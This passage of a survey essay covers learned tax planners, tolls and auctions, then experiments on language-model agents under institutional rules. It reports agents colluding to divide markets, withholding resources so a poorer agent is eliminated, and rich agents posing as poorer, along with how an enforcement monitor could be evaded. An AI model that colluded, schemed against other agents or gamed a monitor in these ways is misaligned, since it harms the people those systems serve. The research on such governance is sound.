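Without a toll, the firms come much closer to the best total of 450 than separate drivers do. The toll of 29 that is right for separate drivers keeps too many of the firms' vehicles off road B, and about half that toll works better. An authority would therefore have to know who owns the vehicles and change the toll when firms merge or grow. A single toll cannot be right for both firms and separate drivers if they share the road.

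The calculation also assumes that each firm cares only about its own costs. A ride-hailing company may win customers when its rival's cars arrive late, which gives it a reason to slow them down. In Csömör, the fleet did not clearly do better with the competitive reward than with the selfish one, but the malicious vehicles in Cologne gained time while delaying everyone else. A toll for entering a zone does little to stop cars from deliberately delaying others, since a car pays the same however much its route delays them.

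## Does it work in an economy?

Unlike a toll, which puts a price on one action, an income tax affects almost every decision about work. People also disagree about what an income tax should achieve, whereas few dispute that shorter journeys are better. If a government taxes incomes and shares out the money, incomes become more equal, but work also pays less, so there may be less to share. Economists call the search for the best compromise optimal taxation.

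*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) uses a learning program for this search. The program sets the tax rates in a small simulated economy whose workers are also learning agents.

### The formula to beat

The program's main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate at each income, which is the tax on the next coin a person earns. Raising the marginal rate at an income of 50 coins discourages people who earn about 50. It also takes more money from everyone who earns over 50, without making their next coin any less worth earning. The formula balances these effects:

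*τ* = (1 − *G*)/(1 − *G* + *αe*).

Here *G* is the value the government puts on an extra coin for people above that income, on a scale where the average for everybody is 1. The number *α* is larger when many people earn about that income and few earn more. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly people respond to taxes, as the percentage by which income rises when the share of each coin a worker keeps rises by 1%.

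If *G* is 0.5 and *α* is 2, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a tax rate of 50%, while an elasticity of 1 gives 20%. Tacchetti and colleagues note that calculated optimal rates range from about 20% to about 80%, depending on the elasticity economists assume. The formula also covers only a single tax period and leaves out trade between people.

### Workers, houses and a planner

In the main experiments, four simulated workers move around a grid that water divides into quarters. They gather wood and stone, and can use one unit of each to build a house. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earns 22.2. Workers can also buy and sell wood and stone by posting offers in a market. Gathering, moving, trading and building take effort. A worker's reward is the change in its utility, which rises with coins (by less for each extra coin) and falls with effort.

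Without taxes, the workers learned to specialise. The two least skilled gathered and sold materials, and the most skilled bought materials and built houses. The remaining worker built a few houses early, then switched to gathering and selling. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the economy is realistic, though they gave the workers the differences in skill that make specialising profitable.

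Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets taken from the US income tax. At the end of the year, it collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the workers. Everyone faces the same rates. The planner can see what the workers own, where they are and what they trade, but not their skill or effort. In the first version, its welfare function is total output times equality, where equality is 1 if everyone has the same number of coins and 0 if one worker has them all.

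The planner and the workers learn at the same time, so each has to keep adapting to the other. If the planner raises a tax rate, the work that used to pay best may no longer do so, and once the workers adjust, the planner's rates may no longer be the best ones. This can cause serious problems early in training, because an untrained planner sets rates at random. A worker that loses most of its income to a random tax may never learn that building houses is worthwhile.

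Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the system in stages. The workers first learned to gather, trade and build without taxes. The researchers then introduced taxes with a cap on the rates, which they raised from 10% to 100% over the first 54 million of 400 million steps. They also gave the planner a bonus for keeping some randomness in its rates, so that the workers faced many different rates. Even with staging, the planner's score swung widely early in training, as Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) report in the final version of *The AI Economist*. The main runs took several thousand hours of processor time, according to Rawat (2026) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

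### What the planner achieved

For the final version, Zheng and colleagues also tested the method on a simpler economy, in which people earn income only once and Saez's formula gives the right answer. The planner's rates matched the formula's to within statistical noise. Rawat ran a similar check on a textbook model of saving and growth. One learning algorithm almost equalled the exact solution, while another did slightly worse and took about 40 times as long. Learning is therefore worth the computing time mainly in economies too complicated for exact methods.

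In the economy with houses and trade, the planner did better than every alternative on the goal it had trained for.

| Version | Compared with | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No tax | Output | −11% |
| 2020 | No tax | Equality | +47% |
| 2020 | Saez formula | Output × equality | +16% |
| 2022 | Saez formula | Output × equality | +12% |
| 2022 | Saez formula | Utility, weighted towards low earners | +8% |

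*All figures from simulated workers.*

The 2018 US tax schedule scored lower than Saez's formula on output times equality. Output was highest with no tax, but it fell less under the planner's taxes than under the formula or the US schedule.

The planner did better than Saez's formula partly because of how its tax rates affected trade. Under the formula's rates, the most skilled worker gathered more of its own wood and stone and bought less from the others. This left it less time to build, which lowered output, and the gatherers sold less, which lowered equality. The planner's rates kept the workers more specialised. The formula leaves out trade, so it could not account for this effect.

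However, the comparison on output times equality favours the planner, which trained on exactly that score. The formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities, though Zheng and colleagues found that one choice of weights also tended to raise output times equality. The planner's lead was smaller on the goal in the last row of the table, which is closer to what the formula maximises.

### How the welfare function decides

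Suppose policy P yields an output of 100 and an equality of 0.6, while policy Q yields 80 and 0.8. On output times equality, Q wins by 64 to 60. On output alone, P wins. If the economy has two workers, the figures correspond to these incomes:

| Policy | Poorer worker | Richer worker | Output | Equality | Output × equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 70 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Q | 32 | 48 | 80 | 0.8 | 64 |

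Moving from P to Q gives the poorer worker 2 more coins and costs the richer one 22. Q still wins because, with two workers, output times equality always equals twice the poorer worker's income. With four workers, as in the simulation, the formula for equality makes the score equal to

2*x*₁ + (4/3)*x*₂ + (2/3)*x*₃ + 0 · *x*₄,

where *x*₁ is the number of coins the poorest worker ends up with and *x*₄ the number the richest does. A coin that stays with the richest worker adds nothing to the score. The planner therefore gains by taking as much from that worker as it can without shrinking the revenue. Multiplying output by equality may look like a neutral compromise, but it embodies a strong judgement about whose income counts.

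The score also doesn't count effort. If everyone worked twice as hard for one extra coin each, the score would rise, even though the workers would be worse off by their own measure. The weighted utility in the 2022 version does subtract effort.

Small changes to the score can reverse the result. If the designer took the square root of equality before multiplying, P would score 77 and Q would score 72. The simulation cannot show which score is right. Zheng and colleagues present their method's ability to work with any welfare function as an advantage. But this leaves the choice to whoever runs the program, unless the people affected vote on the goal, as in the framework described earlier.

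### Shifting income between years

The simulated workers found a way to lower their tax bills. In one run that Zheng and colleagues analyse, the most skilled worker alternated between high and low incomes from year to year.

Suppose the tax is 60% on the first 50 coins a worker earns in a year and 20% on the rest. A worker who earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 30 each year, or 60 in total. If she earns 100 coins in one year and nothing in the next, she pays 30 on the first 50 and 10 on the rest, for a total of 40, which is a third less tax on the same income. If the rates were 20% and then 60%, earning it all in one year would raise her tax from 20 to 40.

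When marginal rates fall as income rises, workers can lower their total tax by bunching income into fewer periods. Both Saez's formula and the learned planner set rates that fell over part of the income range, and workers under both learned to exploit this. The planner's lead was measured with this gaming included, so the gaming didn't eliminate it.

The final version distinguishes tax gaming of this kind from tax evasion, in which people hide income. The simulated workers could not emigrate or hide anything from the planner, so the experiments don't show how well the learned rates would work with taxpayers who can.

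### How high the rates were

Tacchetti and colleagues write that the planner's marginal tax rates were above 50% at all incomes and as high as 80% at lower incomes. They doubt that such rates would be politically acceptable. David Parkes co-wrote both their review and *The AI Economist*, which makes the figures somewhat more credible.

Other descriptions of the rates don't fit these figures well. According to the 2020 version, the planner set a higher top rate than the US schedule or Saez's formula, a lower rate on incomes between 160 and 510 coins, and a mix of higher and lower rates below 160. Rawat says that in the final version the highest rates fell on middle incomes. The planner learned different rates for different goals and maps, so the descriptions may each be accurate for different runs. If so, the results don't support recommending any single tax schedule.

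Low earners can face high marginal rates and still gain money overall if the tax revenue is shared equally. Suppose half of a large population earns 20 coins each and the other half 200, and the tax is 80% on the first 50 coins and 50% on the rest. A low earner pays 16 coins and a high earner pays 115. Everyone then gets back 65.5 coins, which leaves the low earner with 69.5 and the high earner with 150.5. In the 2020 simulations, the least skilled workers also had more coins after tax and refunds under the learned planner than under any alternative.

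The main problem with an 80% rate is that it discourages work. The low earner in this example would have had 65.5 coins without working, so earning 20 coins left her only 4 better off. The simulation can show whether people would keep working on those terms only if its workers respond as people do.

### A test with people

The 2020 version included an experiment with participants in the United States, who earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour. Groups of four played five-minute games under no tax, the US schedule, Saez's formula and a learned schedule, in random order.

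Zheng and colleagues had to simplify the game. They removed the market because none of the trading screens they tried was usable enough, and they made building the only action that took effort. They replaced the planner, which reset the rates every year, with one fixed schedule that had high rates on middle incomes and had done well in simulations. They also divided the income thresholds by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

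The learned schedule did about as well as Saez's formula and the US schedule on output multiplied by equality, and its lead was statistically significant only over no tax. In a separate batch of games, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with fewer coins. Zheng and colleagues call the results encouraging. Tacchetti and colleagues call them "somewhat equivocal" and note that only an earlier version of the paper included them.

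The more cautious reading seems right. The learned planner beat Saez's formula in simulation partly by encouraging trade, but this experiment had no trade and so could not test that advantage. Zheng and colleagues also left out 14 of 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins. They wanted to remove games with bad connections or inactive players, but output was part of what they were measuring, and a tax that made people give up would also have lowered it.

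Unlike the simulated workers, people also blocked each other's access to wood and stone, and some trapped others in corners. In the simulations, workers gained more by trading than by getting in each other's way. Koster and colleagues, by contrast, used data from real players to train the planner that won votes.

### Lucas: people change when policy changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that patterns in past data can mislead a government changing its policy, because people were partly responding to the old policy. Suppose workers each earn 50 coins under a 30% tax, so the government collects 15 coins from each. It might expect to collect 30 by doubling the rate to 60%. But if the elasticity is 0.5, incomes fall to about 38 coins and it collects about 23.

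A more careful forecaster would include the elasticity, but it comes from past behaviour too. If a new schedule makes it profitable to bunch income into alternate years, people may start doing so even if nobody did before. An elasticity measured under the old schedule would not predict this.

Zheng and colleagues claim in the final version that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the simulated workers relearn how to respond as the policy changes. This is true of the simulated workers, but it holds for people only as far as the simulated workers resemble them. The simulated workers maximise a fixed formula, whereas people, as Tacchetti and colleagues point out, rely on rules of thumb, weigh losses more heavily than gains and react to how a choice is presented. Zheng and colleagues reply that rational behaviour is a reasonable assumption for taxes, where the stakes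 are high and decisions recur. This assumption is more convincing for a company with accountants than for a household that has never worked out its marginal tax rate.

Training simulated people to imitate real ones makes them more lifelike, but Lucas's objection applies again because the imitators learn from behaviour under the old rules. Tacchetti and colleagues add that imitation misses sudden collective shifts, such as the jump in telephone ownership once enough people had telephones. A designer can instead try to infer people's goals and calculate how they would act under new rules. But people's past choices reveal little about what they would do in situations they seldom face, so those choices may fit several goals.

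Rawat describes a 2025 model by Kaplowitz which suggests that imperfect learners can resemble people more closely than perfect ones do. The simulated household starts with the ideal saving plan but keeps revising the value it puts on savings as it gains experience. Among real unemployed households, those that had few assets beforehand spend about 50% of a stimulus payment, while those that had more spend about 34%, even if neither group has reached its borrowing limit. The model produces a gap of roughly 20 percentage points. It also reproduces the lasting drop in spending among people who have been unemployed. These results are encouraging, but they concern saving and do not establish that the household would react realistically to a new tax.

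Language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, could also play the workers. But that writing describes life under past policies, so Lucas's objection applies to them too. Huang and colleagues' experiments showed that language models are also sensitive to instructions, so a designer who used them to simulate taxpayers might measure the effect of the prompt instead of the effect of the tax.

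### Hayek: the planner cannot know enough

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner can collect the knowledge an economy depends on. A builder may know that one supplier is unreliable or that a certain road floods in spring, and such facts often change before anyone could report them. Market prices reflect this knowledge without anyone gathering it. If a mine closes, its metal becomes more expensive, and buyers use less of it without needing to know why the price rose.

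The learned planner avoids part of this objection because it sets tax rates, not the price of wood or who builds houses. The workers then act on what they know about their own skill and surroundings. A toll similarly leaves each driver to judge whether a trip is worth the price.

But the planner still sees far more than a tax office, including the whole map, everyone's possessions and every offer in the market. The simulator also already contains much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind. Zheng and colleagues say the planner needs no prior knowledge of the economy, but it learned from 400 million steps of trial and error, which no government could carry out on real people. The programmers supplied the landscape, the skills and the workers' utility function for those trials. If they had got any of these wrong, the planner would have found tax rates suited to an economy different from the real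 one.

Fixed rates need less information. The schedule in the experiment with people used no live data about the map or the market, but Zheng and colleagues still had to adjust its income thresholds after seeing how much people earned.

### Larger simulated economies

Later researchers have moved from four workers to much larger populations. Rawat describes a 2024 model by Mi and colleagues, calibrated to US data, in which up to 10,000 households work, save and spend under a government that sets income taxes. All seven learning methods Mi's team tested produced more welfare than two older approaches. Here too, the households learned to avoid tax.

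In 2025 Mi and colleagues reported a planner for the same kind of economy, tested with 1,000 households. Output per person under its taxes was four times as high as under Saez's formula and nineteen times as high as under the US schedule of 2022. It is hard to believe that any change in income tax could make a real country nineteen times as rich, so these results are more a reason to question the simulated economy than to adopt the taxes.

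Checking a model against known results, as Zheng and colleagues did with their simplest economy, is still useful. Gabriele and colleagues (2026), also in Rawat's survey, built an economy that reproduces one standard textbook model when it has a single household and a different one when it has 529 similar households. Such checks rule out some errors in a simulator, but they don't test it under the unfamiliar conditions for which a government would want it. A larger economy can also settle into more than one outcome. Curry and colleagues found several in a 2022 model with 100 consumers, ten firms, a government and an export market, so a tax that works well in one may do worse in another.

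Some economic problems have no central planner. In RICE-N, a simulation in Rawat's survey, regions of the world trade and negotiate over cuts to their carbon emissions. Under one set of rules, pairs of regions exchange offers. Under another, regions form a club with a common minimum cut, and outsiders pay a tariff that rises with the gap between their cut and the club's. Compared with no negotiation, both sets of rules slowed warming, reduced output slightly and shared the burden more evenly. The club also held together in the cases tested. But the club's designers warn that the tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless richer members send money or technology in return.

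None of this amounts to use by a government. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for the real world, and Tacchetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field was still largely trying to prove that its ideas could work. Rawat's chapter on practical uses of reinforcement learning covers recommendations, bidding, pricing, stock control and physical systems, but has no section on taxes.

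### Why auctions are easier

Many real markets already run on designed rules. Governments auction broadcasting frequencies, and websites auction advertising space. Tacchetti and colleagues also mention related systems that match donated organs to patients and pupils to schools.

An auction deals with Hayek's problem by collecting the knowledge it needs from the bidders. If honest bidding is the best strategy, as when the winner pays the second-highest bid, people bid what they think the item is worth, and the designer does not need to simulate how they learn. Zheng and colleagues point out that this is why earlier work on auctions could avoid training agents and rules together. No comparable rule makes people reveal their skill to a tax office, since a skilled worker can pass for an unskilled one by earning less.

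An auction is also a much narrower setting. It determines who gets certain items and what they pay, and people who dislike the terms can usually stay away. A tax affects how much people work, what they trade and when they report their income, and they can't opt out of it.

Even so, the designer of an auction has to choose a goal. Suppose a government sells two broadcasting licences, one for the north and one for the south. Bidder A wants only the pair and values it at 10. B values the northern licence at 8, and C values the southern one at 7. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule sells to B and C because that creates the most value, 15. It charges each bidder for the loss its presence causes the others, so B pays 3 and C pays 2. The government gets only 5, although A would have paid up to 10.

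A seller who wants as much revenue as possible needs a different design. Economists solved this problem for a single item more than 40 years ago, but they have only partial answers even for two bidders and two items. A neural network called RegretNet rediscovered the best designs in cases where economists already knew them, and raised more revenue than earlier methods in cases where they didn't. The tax planner passed a similar test in its simplest economy. But unlike revenue, which anyone can count, the tax planner's score depends on a disputed welfare function.

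Auctions become harder to design when the same bidders meet repeatedly. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated bidders learned by reinforcement over many auctions. The bidders colluded more often when winners paid their own bids than when winners paid the second-highest bid. When winners pay their own bids, a bidder needs to beat a low rival bid by only one step, so after experimenting, the bidders can easily all return to low bids. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made these auctions more competitive.

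## Does a rule that works for one set of AI models work for another?

The simulated drivers, workers and bidders described so far learned a rule through its effect on their rewards. An agent built on a language model reads the rule as text and reacts straight away, so its response depends on the rule's wording, the model's earlier training and the payoffs. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tested how much models differ in their response to the same rule.

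### Five rules for what follows a failure

In Chen's game, three agents running on the same model hold 12 units of resources between them. They have up to three rounds to put a required amount, the threshold, into a common fund. If they reach it, the game ends and everyone still playing survives. If the fund is short after the first or second round, a rule may eliminate one agent, whose remaining resources are lost. If it is still short after the third, nobody survives. Each agent's goal, set in the prompt, is to survive and become the richest. Elimination represents consequences such as shutting down or slowing an agent.

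Chen took all 19 ways of dividing 12 units among three agents in whole numbers and paired each with every threshold from 1 to 12, which makes 228 settings. Seven models played every setting under five rules, for a total of 33,924 games. Within each setting, only the part of the prompt that stated the rule changed.

| Model | Nobody until the end | Random agent | Agent chosen by vote | Poorest agent | Richest agent |
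|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| gpt-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| claude-3.5-haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

*Average percentage of agents eliminated, by whom the rule eliminates after a failed round.*

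Changing only the rule moved the average by 22 percentage points (gpt-4.1-nano) to 58 percentage points (claude-haiku-4.5), depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for gemini-3-pro and the least safe for four other models.

Chen concludes that there is no safe default. The averages support a slightly weaker claim, because eliminating nobody until the end was the safest rule for six of the seven models. But a designer who chose that rule on this evidence and then switched to gemini-3-pro would lose 41% of the agents, compared with 9% under another rule.

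Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 settings. Under that rule, a poorest agent was eliminated in 30% to 87% of games. Chen also compared the models with simulated players that cooperate whenever the rule makes cooperation stable but sometimes make a random move. Every model lost more agents under this rule than the simulated players did, by 11 to 67 percentage points.

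### Resources of 1, 5 and 6

Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the threshold is 10. They can all survive, for instance by giving 1, 4 and 5. The table shows what happens if nobody contributes in the first round.

| Rule eliminates | Who goes | Resources left | Can the survivors still reach 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end | Nobody | 12 | Yes |
| Random agent | Any of the three | 11, 7 or 6 | One time in three |
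| Agent chosen by vote | Whoever loses the vote | 11, 7 or 6 | Only if the poorest loses |
| Poorest agent | The agent with 1 | 11 | Yes |
| Richest agent | The agent with 6 | 6 | No |

Eliminating the poorest agent does the least damage to the group's resources, but it gives the others a reason to withhold theirs. If the agent with 5 gives everything and the others give nothing, it falls below the agent with 1 and is eliminated instead. If it waits, the poorest agent is eliminated, and the two richer ones can give the 10 units in the next round. They could have given the same 10 units at the start and kept everyone alive. Some agents openly planned to wait. In a game with resources of 0, 2 and 10, one explained that it would give nothing in the first round so that the poorest agent would be eliminated.

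Eliminating the richest agent puts the risk on the one with the most to give. If that agent can cover the threshold alone, its safest move is to contribute the full amount at once, which saves everyone. Chen credits gemini-3-pro's low losses under this rule to rich agents that did so. Here the agent with 6 can't cover 10 alone, so it may try to stop being the richest instead. If it gives 2 and the others give nothing, it has 4 left and the rule eliminates the agent with 5. The survivors' 5 units and the 2 in the fund total only 7, so the group can no longer reach 10.

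Agents running on gpt-4.1-mini often reasoned this way. In the games they failed, 55% of their first-round explanations were about not finishing richest. After an elimination, the survivors could still cover the shortfall in only 33% of games, compared with 96% when the rule eliminated the poorest. The rule therefore protects a group when its rich agents pay up but harms it when they try to look poorer.

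The results of the vote varied most between models, with groups losing 8% of their agents on gpt-4.1-nano and 76% on gpt-5.1. Agents running on gpt-5.1 held back resources to bargain with, and when this failed, first-round contributions reached only 5% of the threshold. Random elimination also worked worst with gpt-5.1, whose agents often reasoned that contributing would not lower their chance of being eliminated.

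### Naming the loser

Chen then tested the wording of the rules on gpt-5.1 in 17 of the settings. One version left out the sentence saying which agent the rule would eliminate, but the rule still worked the same way. In single-round games, a poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the text said the poorest would lose and 22% of the time when it didn't. Leaving the sentence out raised average contributions from 29% of the threshold to 129%.

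In games with three rounds, the protection mostly disappeared. A poorest agent was still eliminated in 65% of games when the text didn't name the loser, compared with 87% when it did. After seeing one elimination, the agents could work out the rule, and they did so in 65% of their later explanations. Not naming the loser also made the rule against the richest agent more dangerous, raising losses by 29 percentage points, because the richest agent no longer knew that it had to pay to survive.

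Chen attributes the difference between 81% and 22% to the naming, not the payoffs. The payoffs were the same, but the anonymous version also left out the fact that the poorest agent would be eliminated. An agent that doesn't know this has no reason to hold back for safety, so even a perfectly rational player might contribute more. A cleaner test of wording kept the information and removed only the dramatic language, and a poorest agent was still eliminated in 84% of games. Replacing the goal of becoming the richest with a cooperative one lowered the figure to 68%. The model therefore responded to the information in the rule and to its stated goal, but hardly at all to the tone.

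Nobody appears to have replicated Chen's experiment yet.

### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a written ban with enforced penalties in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms can each sell two products, and each firm makes a different one more cheaply.

Suppose two firms can each sell two products, and the price of each product is $100 minus the number of units sold. Each product costs one firm $40 a unit and the other $50, and each firm has a different cheaper product. At equilibrium both firms sell both products, the price of each is about $63, and each firm earns about $722 a round. If each firm sells only its cheaper product, the price rises to $70 and each earns $900. Either firm could then earn another $100 by entering the other's market, so the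 arrangement lasts only if neither does.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that firms run by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided a market in this way without being told to. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the set-up with three newer models, which played against copies of themselves and against each other, and ran 90 games under each of three arrangements. The first had no rule against collusion. In the second, the prompt banned collusion but set no penalties. In the third, a program monitored the market and applied a public schedule of penalties, which began with a warning, moved to fines rising from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and ended with suspension from the market. Each firm saw its own standing and its rival's in every round.

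Such a schedule deters collusion if the chance of a penalty times its size is at least the extra profit. In the example, dividing the market brings each firm $178 more a round. A $200 fine is enough if the firm pays it every time, but not if the program detects the collusion only half the time.

| Firms run by | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
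| GPT-5 Mini | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini and GPT-5 Mini | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Grok | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| All | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

*Average collusion score, from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).*

The penalties lowered the score in all six line-ups and cut the share of games with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%. The ban alone left that share at 44.4%. The ban seems to have helped with Grok-4 Fast and backfired with GPT-5 Mini, but each line-up's figure comes from only 15 games, so part of the difference may be chance.

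The firms did not always obey the enforced rule either. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it intervened in 81 of the 90 games.

The experiment probably makes the penalties look more effective than they were. The collusion score measures how far the firms divided the market, not the prices that buyers paid, and the program based its penalties partly on signs of that division. Its notices also advised firms to sell both products, which lowers the score directly. A firm could follow that advice and still keep prices high by producing little of each.

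Other studies of collusion agree only in part. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the competitive equilibrium, while expected damages for overcharging brought them close to it. A new competitor that priced at random lowered them further. Garra also repeated an earlier experiment on prompt wording, using DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of GPT-4. The same prompt again led to higher prices, but the results were further from those of a monopoly.

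In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by contrast, a simple instruction to avoid collusion was enough on its own to push prices below the competitive equilibrium, almost down to cost. The study used different models and a market in which firms set prices instead of quantities, so it does not refute the Cournot result, but it is a reason not to assume that written bans never work. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites the Cournot study but isn't a replication, because it examines what keeps collusion going once it has formed. No one seems to have independently tested the penalty schedule itself yet.

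### Contracts, mediators and repetition

Fines need an authority to impose them, but agents can also bind themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in four social dilemmas. Six models played in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions. Each had instructions to maximise its own points, so the test did not rely on prosocial agents.

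In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract that makes any defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is best whatever the other does. A mediator can achieve the same without payments. Players can delegate their decision to the mediator, which cooperates if both delegate and defects if only one does, so delegating never leaves players worse off than choosing for themselves. The agents wrote the contracts and the mediators' instructions themselves and voted on which to use.

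Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could punish each other. Under reputation, players met new partners each time and saw those partners' records.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
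| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

*Average payoff against all the models, where 0 is everyone defecting and 1 is everyone cooperating. Contract payments can push a model above 1.*

Reputation did worst, at 0.32 when agents saw only their partner's record and 0.23 when they also saw the records of earlier partners. Yet Tewolde and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, each kind of mechanism can sustain full cooperation among rational players. The theorem doesn't rule out equilibria in which everyone defects, and it cannot show which equilibrium a given model will reach.

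The best mechanism also differed between models. Claude earned most with a mediator, GPT-4o with repetition, and the others with contracts. Claude's results under contracts varied widely between games, so its ranking of the mechanisms could change in a larger test. GPT-4o showed a clearer weakness, often failing to hand its decision to the mediator and sometimes picking at random to stay unpredictable even when it recognised the better choice.

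Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who switch to whichever model earns more. After 1,000 steps, the average rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediators or contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. The models did not learn during the simulation, and the gains came from users leaving the weaker ones. The figures in the table are therefore a better guide for a platform where many people keep an older model.

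Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the comparison covers only particular versions of each mechanism. Reputation might do better, for example, if the agents could first agree on how to judge a partner's record.

### Roles that outweigh payoffs

Designers often give agents a role, such as a regulator or a factory owner, to simulate how people would respond to a policy. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested whether such agents follow their payoffs. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and each chose between a green action and a harmful or passive one. In 41 scenarios, everyone choosing green was an equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium was for the industrialist to pollute and nobody to stop it. In one of these, an embargo on green technology had made polluting seven times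 as profitable as before.

The experimenters varied whether the agents received a description of their role's motives and whether they saw a full table of payoffs. They used four small open models and ran each scenario five times.

| Model | Polluting scenarios: role described | Polluting scenarios: no description | Green scenarios: no description, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios: no description, payoffs shown |
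|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0% | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | about 0% | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

*Share of runs that ended in an equilibrium. Payoffs were shown in both polluting columns.*

Agents given a role description almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Without the description, the two Qwen models usually reached it and the other two models never did. Rewording the description also changed the results, with seven versions producing more than two different outcomes per scenario on average.

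Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the Qwen models follow payoffs when the role descriptions are removed. The green scenarios cast doubt on this. The payoffs there support the green outcome, yet showing them without a role description cut Qwen2.5-32B's success from 96.1% to 16.6%. Agents that followed their incentives should have kept succeeding. The Qwen agents may have misread the payoff table, which had 16 rows of four numbers, or become more selfish without working out which choices served them best.

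The measure also magnifies small changes, because a run succeeds only if all four agents choose correctly. If each agent independently does so 64% of the time, only about 17% of runs succeed. Still, the role descriptions changed the outcomes enough to support the earlier worry about using language models to simulate taxpayers.

### When the model changes

All of these games are much simpler than real deployments. Chen's agents can't talk to each other, the Cournot market has only two firms, and the agents in the role experiment choose only once. None of the experiments included the strongest models available by late 2026, and the role experiment used far weaker ones. More capable models will not necessarily be safer under a given rule. In Chen's study, gemini-3-pro and gpt-5.1 were the only models that failed when nobody faced elimination until the end, and they also eliminated the poorest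 agent most often.

Results that held for every model tested, such as the danger of eliminating the poorest agent, are more likely to carry over to other models than a ranking of rules. Even a model's willingness to cooperate depends on the game. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Without a manager or communication, Claude cooperated 100% of the time, Grok 16% of the time, and Qwen never. But in CoopEval's dilemmas, Claude almost always defected when there was no mechanism.

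Replacing a model with a newer one from the same company can change the result. Under the rule that eliminates the poorest, claude-3.5-haiku lost 19% of its agents, about as many as under random elimination. With claude-haiku-4.5, losses rose to 46% under that rule but barely changed under random elimination. A designer who had tested only the older model would have judged the two rules about equally safe. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that even modified versions of the same underlying model cooperated at different rates from the originals under identical incentives.

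Chen therefore proposes approving a rule only for a particular setting and model version. The designer sets limits in advance on how often the group may fail or sacrifice a member, runs trials, and rejects any rule that exceeds them. Any change to the model, the prompt, the agents' resources or the way they work together requires new trials. After deployment, somebody also has to check whether the losses keep falling on the same kind of agent. Tewolde suggests publishing a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, listing its requirements, guarantees, test results and known failures.

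Whoever approves a rule would need far more trials per setting than these experiments included. Chen played each combination of setting, rule and model four to six times, which is enough to average results over 228 settings but not to judge a single setting. If a rule fails in 5% of games, a tester who plays four games will see no failure 81% of the time, and would need 59 games for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Testing mixed groups would take even more games, because seven models can fill three places in 84 combinations, and Chen tested the seven in which all three agents ran on the same model.

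## Who has the authority to set and change the incentives?

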